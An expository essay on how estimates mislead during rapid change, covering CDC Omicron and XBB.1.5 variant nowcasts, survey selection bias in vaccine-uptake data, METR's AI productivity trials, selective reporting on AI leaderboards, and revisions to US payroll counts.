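This is accurate, but it does not explain why later data pushed the estimate back up. One possible reason is that laboratories worked at different speeds. Laboratories in several states were still sequencing their first Omicron outbreaks when the CDC made its early estimates, according to CBS News' *Omicron now 95% of new COVID-19 infections in U.S., CDC estimates*. The estimated national share could therefore move in either direction depending on whose results arrived first. Laboratories had also prioritized samples that looked like Omicron, which probably inflated the early estimates.

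David O'Connor, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that the 73% figure had "seemed high" and rested on relatively few sequences. He also complained that it had received far more attention than its interval, HealthDay reported.

Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more concerned about the consequences. Many hospitals had suspended monoclonal antibody treatments because most did not work against Omicron, and the one that did was in short supply. Adalja told a radio station, in an interview reported by Audacy, that patients with Delta might have gone without a treatment that could have helped them. He blamed headlines that left out the estimate's upper and lower bounds.

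The CDC's bulletins support part of this criticism. The bulletin of 17 December gave Omicron's share as 2.9% without an interval, and one passage stated the number as if it were a measurement. The share for that week was later found to be several times higher. The CDC's later *Interpretive Summary for January 7, 2022* (2022) printed the interval next to the estimate in the text, but it assigned the 95.4% estimate to the week ending 1 January in one place and to the week ending 25 December in another. Because a share can rise by 18 points in a week, a one-week dating error matters more than most sampling errors.

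Jerome Adams, a former US surgeon general, partly defended the CDC, telling Fox News that it had probably been only "a week or two ahead" of what would happen anyway. The arithmetic supports the shorter end of that range. A weekly figure is an average over seven days, and a curve with a 3.2-day doubling time that passes through 40% on Wednesday 15 December runs from 26% on Sunday to 56% on Saturday. It reaches 66% on Monday 20 December, when the CDC published its estimate, and 73% a day or two later.

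So the estimate was badly wrong for the week it described but close to right for the day many people read it. A hospital deciding how to treat new patients needs an estimate closer to the current share. Adalja's point still partly holds, because with Omicron at 66–73%, roughly three in ten new infections would still have been Delta, and patients already in hospital had mostly caught the virus earlier, when Delta was more common.

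### The XBB.1.5 revision a year later

The CDC made a similar error with XBB.1.5, a descendant of Omicron, at the end of 2022. According to its *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2023), the latest direct estimate, for the week of 10 December, was about 4%. The model projected that XBB.1.5 would reach about 41% by 31 December, with a range of 23% to 61%. A week later, after receiving more data from mid-December and some that had been delayed by the holidays, the CDC cut the estimate to 18%, with a range of 9% to 33%.

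The revised estimate was below the entire original range. It was still a projection, so it does not by itself prove that the original range missed the true share, but the variant's later growth makes a miss very likely. Ma, Shirk and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, estimated a doubling time of 7.0 days for XBB.1.5. If its share had been 41% on 31 December, growth at that rate would have taken it to 58% a week later, but it did not become predominant nationally until the week ending 28 January.

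Part of the error again came from the slope. A rise from 4% to 41% in three weeks requires the odds to double every 5.2 days. At the later estimate of 7.0 days, 4% would have become 25%. The faster doubling explains about 16 of the 23 points between the two nowcasts, and the new mid-December data presumably account for much of the rest. XBB.1.5 was spreading less than half as fast as the first Omicron wave, but the projection covered a longer period because the last direct estimate was three weeks old.

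The revised projection was hardly more precise about the variant's growth than the one from a week earlier, although the CDC described it as having "a higher degree of certainty". Its range narrowed from 38 percentage points to 24 mostly because intervals on the percentage scale shrink as a share moves away from 50%. In both ranges, the odds at the upper limit are about five times the odds at the lower limit.

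Intervals shrink in the same way near 100%. The estimate for the week ending 1 January 2022 had an interval 4.1 points wide. For the following week, the CDC's *Interpretive Summary for January 14, 2022* (2022) put Omicron at 98.3% with an interval of 2.2 points, which was narrower in percentage points but wider in log-odds. A narrow interval at the end of a takeover is therefore little evidence of how well the method works in the middle of one.

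The CDC has also lengthened the period it projects, from the latest two weeks to three by 2022 and to four in May 2023. According to Ma and colleagues, the number of samples sequenced each week fell from about 65,000 in January 2022 to about 4,400 in April 2023. With a fifteenth of the sequences, the standard error of a new variant's growth rate is nearly four times as large, other things being equal.

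### Faster sequencing in Austria

Austria's record was much better. *Genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 evolution by a centralised pipeline* (Frank, Acitores Balboa and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sequenced around 2,000 samples a week between January 2021 and March 2023, with a median of 11 days from taking a sample to submitting its sequence. The system read only selected parts of the virus's genome, mainly the region that best distinguishes the variants, which made the work cheaper and simpler.

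To nowcast the current mix of variants, the team estimated each variant's growth over the previous three weeks, projected its case count, and scaled the projections to match the current total of COVID-19 cases. The median error was 0.7 percentage points, and 81% of the predicted shares were within 3 points of the value later measured. The largest errors, all below 5 points, occurred only when one variant was rapidly replacing another.

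Cutting the delay from the American median of 15 days to 11 improves the estimate because the projection spans fewer days and the newest data contain more of the new variant. If Omicron's share is 21% today and its odds double every 3.2 days, its share was 1% in data from 15 days ago and 2.4% in data from 11 days ago. With 10,000 sequences a week, the shorter delay narrows the 95% interval for today's share from 11–35% to 15–27%.

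Austria's sampling method probably contributed to its success, along with its speed. The health agency selected samples to represent each province and week, and one central laboratory processed each week's batch together. That made the national estimate less dependent on which laboratories reported first. Frank and colleagues credit the representative sampling for the precision of their nowcasts.

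Two features of the test make the results look somewhat better than they would in a crisis. The median covers more than two years, including long periods when one variant accounted for nearly all cases and almost any method would have been accurate. The team also compared its predictions with shares that the same system measured later, so a bias in who gave samples would have affected both, and the comparison would not have revealed it. Even so, the maximum error stayed below 5 points over a period that included the arrival of Omicron, so large errors are not inevitable when a variant spreads fast.

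### How accurate are such projections usually?

The largest favourable test, covering eight countries, is reported in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (2024). Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford reconstructed the sequence data that were available on the 1st and 15th of each month in 2022. They ran several models on each reconstructed dataset, including the kind of multinomial logistic regression that the CDC uses. The models are called fitness models because they estimate how much faster each variant spreads than the others. The researchers then compared the models' estimates with the variant shares calculated after the late sequences had arrived.

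Projecting a growth curve roughly halved the mean error. For the United States, the logistic regression's nowcasts had a median error of 0.4 percentage points and a mean error of 2.3, compared with 0.6 and 5.1 for a simple method that averaged the last seven days with data and projected no growth. Thirty days ahead, the mean error was 6.3 points for the regression and 13.1 for the simple method.

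Across the eight countries, the regression's median error for the current day was between 0.3 and 2.0 points, but its mean error was between 2.2 and 8.6, because most nowcasts were almost exactly right and a few were far off. Abousamra and colleagues found that estimates of a variant's growth advantage changed sharply in its first one to three weeks, so accuracy tended to be worst when a variant was new, which is also when public-health bodies most want accurate nowcasts.

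The team's error measure also makes large misses look smaller. For each country and date, it averages the error over all the variants, including those that had nearly disappeared. If a model overestimates one variant by 33 points, underestimates the other main variant by 33, and gets five minor variants right, the average error is only 9.4 points. The error in the CDC's first Omicron estimate would look much smaller by this measure.

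The test period also limits the American results. By the first test date, 1 January 2022, Omicron had already replaced Delta almost everywhere in the United States. The variants that took over there later in the year spread more slowly, and Ma and colleagues found that the fastest, BA.2.12.1, doubled every 5.4 days. The results therefore show that fitness models handle ordinary takeovers well, but they don't cover Omicron's replacement of Delta, when the CDC's nowcast failed most visibly.

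When the team reran the model with some of the sequences from Britain and Denmark removed, accuracy rose with the number of sequences up to about 1,000 a week, though 200 a week gave most of the benefit. Fitting all the countries together also improved accuracy, because early data on a variant from one country informed the growth estimates for others. This helped most in countries with few sequences, such as Vietnam and Trinidad and Tobago, and made little difference in the United States and Britain.

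The models' 95% prediction intervals were much less reliable than their central estimates. In the countries that sequenced the most, the intervals contained fewer than half of the shares later observed. Abousamra and colleagues suspect that sequence counts vary more than random sampling would predict, and that a variant's growth advantage changes as it evolves. More sequencing solves neither problem, so the countries with the most data can have the most overconfident nowcasts.

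## Who and what gets tested

The usual interval around a variant's share assumes that every infection was equally likely to reach a sequencing laboratory. But the chance differs between people and can depend on the variant itself. Unlike sampling error, the resulting selection bias shifts repeated samples in the same direction, so a larger sample does not remove it.

### Why a bigger sample can mislead more

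The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the gap between a sample's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation, also across the population, between being in the sample and that quantity. In a random sample from a population of N people, ρ is almost zero, typically about ±1/√N.

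Suppose half of a population has been vaccinated, and vaccinated people are 1.5 times as likely as others to answer a survey. Three in five respondents will then be vaccinated, however many people answer.

| Responses | Estimated share | Usual 95% interval | ρ | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 57.0–63.0% | 0.006 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 59.7–60.3% | 0.067 | 25 |

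Both surveys' estimates are 10 points too high. The error is about three times the half-width of the interval in the small survey and about 33 times in the large one. The last column gives the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. It is no higher for the large survey, even though that survey has 99,000 more answers.

If ρ stays fixed instead, a larger sample shrinks the error and the interval at nearly the same rate. Dividing the error in Meng's formula by the standard error, σ/√n for a sample of n people, gives ρ√(N − n). For 255 million US adults and a ρ of only 0.005, a survey's estimate would be about 80 standard errors from the truth, whether it had 1,000 respondents or 250,000.

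### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

Survey researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the CDC collected counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys that asked adults about vaccination between January and May 2021.

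| Survey | Typical size | Recruitment | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys overestimated uptake. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on the study's chart, but in April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10, which was 99.99% smaller than its actual sample size. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

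The CDC's figure also comes from a single vintage of the data, that of 26 May 2021, and late reports could still have raised it. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the count 5% higher or lower. Delphi–Facebook's error then ranged from 14 to 20 percentage points, so incomplete records cannot explain the error.

Part of the explanation is that people without a four-year college degree were less likely to have had a vaccine, and the Delphi–Facebook sample had nearly 20 percentage points too few of them. Its weights, which give more influence to groups with too few respondents, adjusted for age and gender but not directly for education or race. The Household Pulse weights adjusted for both, but that survey's estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Weights can correct only for characteristics that the survey records, and people who answer surveys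 may differ from others of the same age, race and education.

Axios–Ipsos did better because of how it recruited people, which included giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. Small size alone was not an advantage, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India as in the United States. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated first-dose uptake by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 overestimated it by 14.

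### When a biased sample gives the right trend

The two large American surveys overstated the level of uptake and also how fast it was rising, at least in percentage points. Bradley and colleagues found that the surveys' errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 by mid-May.

Growing errors do not have to mean that the selection was changing. Let p be the true share of the population with some characteristic, and suppose that people who have it are k times as likely as others to enter the sample. The odds in the sample are then k times the true odds, and

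log-odds in the sample = ln k + true log-odds.

If k is constant, the whole curve shifts vertically by ln k and its slope stays correct. On the percentage scale, the same k produces an error that is small near 0% and 100% and largest in between. With k = 2.2, a true share of 4% appears as 8%, and one of 60% appears as 77%. The error grows from 4 points to 17, much like Delphi–Facebook's, even though nobody's willingness to answer has changed.

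Meng's correlation would rise by about half between those two dates if the sample size stayed the same. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that a rising correlation need not mean that people's response behaviour has changed. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from researchers who worked with the survey data, argues that the correlation therefore cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The reply is right about the correlation, but the published trend is still wrong. A reader who sees uptake rise from 8% to 77% will think that 69% of adults had a first dose between the two dates, when the true figure in this example is 56%.

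The value of k is not always constant either. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of adults aged 18 to 59 with the official vaccination rate. Seven of the eight surveys whose fieldwork began between February and June 2021 underestimated the rate, while most of the later ones overestimated it. A fixed preference for vaccinated respondents could not have produced both errors. Because these were different surveys, differences in their methods may explain some of the reversal.

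When k changes, the slope of the sample's log-odds is wrong by the daily change in ln k, and a nowcast carries that error forward.

### The S-gene signal and Omicron

In December 2021, American laboratories had an easy way to pick out probable Omicron samples before sequencing them. One common PCR test looks for three parts of the virus's genome, including part of the S gene, the gene for the spike protein. Omicron's S gene lacks a short stretch, so the test often misses that part but detects the other two. Virologists call this pattern S-gene target failure. Delta rarely showed it, though it is not unique to Omicron.

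Health departments used the signal to find the first cases. Krista Queen, who ran a sequencing laboratory in Louisiana, told Popular Science that in early December the state's health department was prioritising samples with the signal, as were other health departments across the country. "When you go looking for that [variant], it's going to inflate the prevalence," she said.

Suppose laboratories are equally likely to sequence Omicron and other samples at the start of a week, but twice as likely to sequence Omicron samples by the end. Selection alone doubles Omicron's odds in the sequenced data over those seven days, which adds ln 2 / 7, or 0.099 a day, to their apparent growth rate. If the true odds double every 3.2 days, their growth rate is 0.217 a day, but the apparent rate is 0.316 a day, a doubling every 2.2 days.

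A nowcast that projects the steeper slope 15 days ahead inflates the odds by a factor of e^(0.099 × 15), or 4.4. If Omicron's true share was 1% when the data ended, today's share is 21%, but this projection gives 53%. The projection also starts too high, because the last samples show a share of about 2% instead of 1%. With both errors, it reaches 70%.

A regression would pick up only part of a change from the last week, but that part can be large for a variant as new as Omicron.

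This effect is large enough that selection could plausibly have caused the CDC's 73% estimate, whose odds were about four times those of the later figure of roughly 40%, but there is little evidence that it did. Lambrou and colleagues report that the CDC's weights adjusted for known oversampling of S-gene failures. This would have removed the bias where laboratories declared their preference and the CDC had measured it correctly, but not where a laboratory or local health department chose samples without recording it. The same paper still lists prioritising such samples as a possible source of bias. Selection alone could have produced the 1.7-day doubling time implied by the CDC's first estimate only if the uncorrected preference had risen almost fourfold in a week. Slower laboratories and ordinary sampling error probably contributed too.

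The S-gene signal can also be used to check sequencing, if a laboratory records it for every positive test. Scobie, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Spike Gene Target Amplification in a Diagnostic Assay*, used results from a national pharmacy chain that tested all its samples with the same kit. The median time to a result was 2 days, compared with 16 for sequencing. When XBB.1.5 spread a year after the first Omicron wave, the signal was reversed, because the test detected the S gene in the new variant but not in most of its competitors.

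For the week ending 24 December 2022, the two sources agreed. Variants with a detectable S gene made up 21.5% of infections according to sequencing and 20% according to the PCR results. For the week ending 14 January, the CDC's nowcast was 50.6%, while the PCR estimate was 40%, with an interval of 36–45%. A week later, the CDC lowered that nowcast to 45.5%, closer to the estimate from the faster PCR source. The PCR results have their own selection problems, since people who get tested at a pharmacy are not typical of everyone infected, but a laboratory's interest in a new variant does not affect who gets tested there.

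### METR's trials with software developers

AI evaluators face the same problem when the mix of people or tasks in a study depends on how useful AI has become. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming.

Its first trial used AI tools from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7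 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

The coin flip made the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it could not make those tasks representative of all programming, and Becker and colleagues do not claim that it did. This limitation became much more serious in the follow-up, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together, they submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

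| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to faster work, though the interval around each includes the possibility of no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part than before. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to risk working without AI.

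In an invented example of holding back tasks, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. One year, AI halves the time for 20 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 10% overall. The developer submits all 100, and the trial measures a 10% saving. The next year, AI halves the time for 50 tasks and saves 25%, but the developer holds back 20 of those 50. AI halves the time for only 30 of the 80 tasks submitted, so the trial measures a saving of about 19%. The trial therefore measures a rise of 9 percentage points when the actual rise is 15.

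This reluctance grows as AI becomes more useful, so the study loses more of the relevant tasks the faster AI improves. A constant reluctance would have mattered less for the trend. Recruiting ten times as many developers would narrow the intervals but would not recover the missing tasks.

Other problems probably pushed the estimate the same way. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, work without AI looked faster than it was. Time records were also becoming unreliable, because developers using an AI agent often did something else while it ran.

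METR argues that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It still calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes somewhat further, concluding that recent models cause a material acceleration and that the true effect is probably larger than in the raw data. The direction of the bias is well supported, since developers explained why they were withholding the tasks AI helped with most. Neither the trial nor the interviews can establish its size, and METR's published intervals don't account for the missing tasks.

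Retesting ten of the original sixteen developers does not solve the problem either. Comparing the same people at two dates removes some differences between individuals, but the first figure, 19% slower with AI, is an average over all sixteen, while the second, 18% faster, covers only the ten who returned. Those ten may also have been the ones who least minded working without AI.

Each of METR's possible redesigns has a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the restriction. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment would reduce the selection of tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part.

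Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they have selection problems too. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The survey's result is too high if AI enthusiasts were more likely to respond, whereas the trial's result is probably too low. Respondents also put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, close to when the developers in the first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The survey measured reported value instead of speed and covered a wider range of people, so both results could be right. METR suspects that the largest reported gains are exaggerated.

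### Which models reach outside testers

Selection also affects which AI systems get measured. METR adds a model to its best-known chart mainly when it expects the model to advance the frontier, according to the critique *How to game the METR plot*. This is a sensible use of limited staff if the goal is to measure the best available performance, but it makes the chart a poor guide to typical models, and an unexpectedly capable model could go unmeasured. The tasks are selected too. METR (2026) notes that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years.

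AI companies decide which unreleased models outsiders see. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026. As The Next Web reported, the arrangement is voluntary and has no basis in statute. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacks the authority to require such testing.

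By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Anyone using such assessments to track AI progress would have to account for changes in who submits models. If one of the three new companies had a model unusually good at, for example, finding software flaws, the best result on record would jump when the company joined, even if the model had existed for months. If a company stopped submitting its strongest models, progress would appear to stall. Outsiders would have trouble telling either effect from a real change in the pace of progress, partly because the government publishes too little about how the process works. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House would share details of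 its new vetting framework only with a select group of companies.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Even when companies submit many models, they may publish only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions at once and could choose which to release. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models in 2025.

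Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky versions. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, and its usual 95% interval of 19.6 points either way will miss the true value about half the time. The interval would have been valid for a version chosen before the votes came in. If a company used to test one version and now tests 27, its published scores rise by about 20 points with no improvement in its models.

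Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since each score had an interval of roughly ±20 points, but a company benefits from such noise when it can discard the lower score.

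The two sides disagree more about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues ran simulations, but their results are inconsistent. One passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The smaller figure is more credible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone, because scores based on 3,000 votes are much less noisy than those of Cohere's copies. Real differences between versions can add to the gain, and LMArena argues that choosing the better version is then a legitimate use of testing.

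That defence works only if the company releases the version it tested, because new votes on one model cannot correct another model's score. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

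The leaderboard has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several anonymous versions and see the results privately. A score from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies that want a score listed before release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model. These rules deal with most of the bias from luck, but only after a delay, so the score is least reliable in the first days after a launch, when it probably gets the most attention.

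It is less clear how common selective reporting is across other benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on 9 benchmarks that leading AI companies had publicly reported with those on 10 that they had not. If companies were tuning their models for the reported benchmarks, or publishing only flattering scores, their models should have looked more capable on those benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a very large bias, but with so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest one.

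Independent repetition would settle more cases, but it is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and found that for 98.2% of them only one party, either the developer or an outside tester, had reported a result. The share of results that came only from developers was 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Selective publication by developers is therefore harder to detect for agents, whose capabilities are changing especially fast.

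## When the statistical model assumes the wrong kind of change

A nowcast's interval can miss the true value even with no reporting delay and a perfectly random sample, because its formula assumes the statistical model is correct. A standard 95% interval has 95% coverage only if the model's assumptions hold, so statisticians call it conditional on the model. Many models assume that a quantity stays the same or changes at a constant rate, and those assumptions are least reliable when the quantity is changing fast.

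### A ten-day average of a rising quantity

Suppose a quantity rises by 1 point a day and is measured once a day, with an error whose standard deviation is 5 points. To reduce the noise, an analyst averages the latest ten readings. They are 4.5 days old on average, so the estimate lags today's value by 4.5 points. Its standard error is 5/√10, or 1.58 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.1 points.

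This interval contains today's value only if random error raises the average by at least 1.4 points, which happens about 19% of the time. With four times as many readings a day, the interval shrinks to ±1.5 points but the lag stays at 4.5, so the interval contains today's value only about 1 time in 10,000. The interval is correct for the average value over the ten days rather than for today's value.

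This rise is hard to detect from the readings. The estimated slope has a standard error of 0.55 points a day, so a standard test for a trend would miss the rise more than half the time. The statisticians Copas and Eguchi describe a tacit assumption that a model with an acceptable fit also gives sound inferences. They add that people like simple models because these tend to give narrower intervals.

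### The best window depends on the speed

A shorter window lags less but averages out less noise. If the quantity rises by b points a day and each reading has standard deviation σ, an average over w days has

mean squared error = b²(w − 1)²/4 + σ²/w.

The first term is the square of the lag and the second is the sampling variance. The table uses b = 1 and σ = 5, and gives the typical error as the square root of the mean squared error.

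| Window | Lag | Standard error | Typical error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 2 days | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 4 days | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 91% |
| 7 days | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 65% |
| 10 days | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 19% |

A four-day window gives the smallest error. Its interval still falls short of 95% coverage, because the window reduces noise but adds some lag, and the interval accounts only for the noise.

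The best window also depends on how fast the quantity is changing, which the analyst may not know. At a tenth of a point a day, the best window is 17 days, and the interval covers today's value about 90% of the time. If the speed then rises to 1 point a day, the estimate from the same window lags by 8 points and its interval almost never covers today's value. Tests on quiet years would have given the analyst good evidence for the 17-day window.

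Rolling averages of accuracy have the same lag. Rieger, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts to track changes*, simulated a nowcast whose success at predicting the direction of change rose and fell over the year. A rolling estimate of its success rate followed this cycle with a delay. A nowcast's recent accuracy can therefore look good for some time after the nowcast has started to fail.

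Fitting a straight line to the ten readings removes the lag if the slope is constant. The standard error at today's date rises to 2.94 points, because the analyst must estimate a slope as well as a level. The typical error is almost the same as for the four-day average, but the interval, now ±5.8 points, contains the true value the full 95% of the time.

A change in slope makes the fitted line inaccurate. Suppose that five days ago the quantity went from rising 1 point a day to rising 3. The fitted line is then 1.8 points too low today, and coverage falls to about 90%, or 76% with four times the data. The error is much larger if readings take ten days to arrive and the slope changed just after the newest one. The projection is then 20 points too low, and its interval of ±16 points covers today's value only 31% of the time, or 0.2% with four times the data.

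### What more data does to a wrong model

Bayesian intervals have the same weakness. A Bayesian analysis combines prior beliefs with data to produce a posterior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a parameter. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of that probability. Such intervals also have about 95% coverage if the model is right and there are plenty of data, a result known as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

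Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates, as data accumulate, on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the process that produced the data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much worse the model predicts the data than the true process would. If a model assumes a constant level but the quantity is rising steadily, the closest fit is the quantity's value in the middle of the window. More data make the posterior more certain of that value, even though the current value is higher.

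The interval can also have the wrong width, even for this closest value. With a single parameter and a large number n of observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), while the estimate's actual variance across samples is about J/(nV²). V measures how sharply the model's average fit worsens away from the best value, and J measures how much the slope of the fit varies from one observation to the next. The two are equal if the model is right, but J can be larger or smaller than V if the model is wrong.

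Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes readings have a standard deviation of 1. If the true figure is 2, the model's 95% credible interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time, however large the sample. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) concludes that credible intervals from models with several levels, such as patients within hospitals, can also be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true process.

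Statisticians can correct the width of the interval by using the sandwich variance, J/(nV²), but this doesn't change the interval's centre. In the ten-day example, the corrected interval would be valid for the value 4.5 days ago.

### Choosing a model and then forgetting the choice

Analysts usually try several models and keep the one that fits best. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that analysts who do this admit they do not know the right model, but then calculate the interval as if they had known it all along. The search also makes the fit look better than it is. When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a standard series of airline data, the standard deviation of the errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. A 95% interval based on the smaller figure would cover about 67% of new values, assuming normal errors.

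Chatfield also describes *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995), which analyzed ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. Their predictions were often very different, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Analysts normally count only the uncertainty about the future within their chosen model, which Draper estimated was about 20% of the total variance. An interval based on that 20% is about 45% as wide as one based on the total variance.

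The choice of model matters most when one model allows permanent change and the other does not. Chatfield gives an example in which two models fitted the same series about equally well. One was stationary, meaning that the modelled series keeps returning to a fixed average, while the other allowed the series to drift away permanently. The series later rose sharply, and both models predicted it poorly, but the second model's prediction intervals were much wider, which was more realistic. The difference in interval width between the models was far larger than any uncertainty about the parameters within either model.

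### New businesses and the US payroll count

The monthly US payroll estimate depends partly on a model of this kind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys more than 100,000 businesses and government agencies and measures job growth among those that responded in two consecutive months. *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) explains that a new business cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee. A business that has closed rarely reports it, and the BLS cannot easily tell it from one that has stopped responding.

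The BLS first assumes that businesses that stop responding grow at the same rate as the others, so jobs at new businesses roughly offset jobs lost at closed ones. It then uses its "net birth-death model" to forecast the remaining difference, and adds that forecast. For most of the model's history, the forecast used only the pattern of about five earlier years. According to the bureau's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the approach can be accurate when openings and closings follow predictable seasonal patterns, but sharp changes in trend can cause large errors. In the year to March 2025, the forecasts made up more than 70% of the published growth in private payrolls.

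Once a year, the BLS replaces its March jobs estimate with a near-complete count from unemployment insurance records. In the *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), it lowered the figure for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. Over the previous ten years, the average revision in either direction was 0.2%.

The published intervals cover much less than this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges in its handbook that its variance figures include only sampling error. For July 2022, its *Employment change by industry with confidence intervals* gave a gain of 528,000 jobs with a 90% interval of about ±116,000. The 2025 revision averages about 72,000 jobs a month over twelve months, which would fit inside such an interval. Independent monthly errors would partly cancel, giving an interval of about ±400,000 for the year. The actual errors mostly added up, and the total revision was more than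 twice that.

Decker attributes only 14% of the 2025 revision to the birth-death model. Most of the rest came from the survey. In its *Preliminary Benchmark* of September 2025, the BLS said that businesses had reported fewer employees in their insurance records than in the survey, and that businesses that did not respond to the survey had fewer employees than those that did, which is a form of selection bias.

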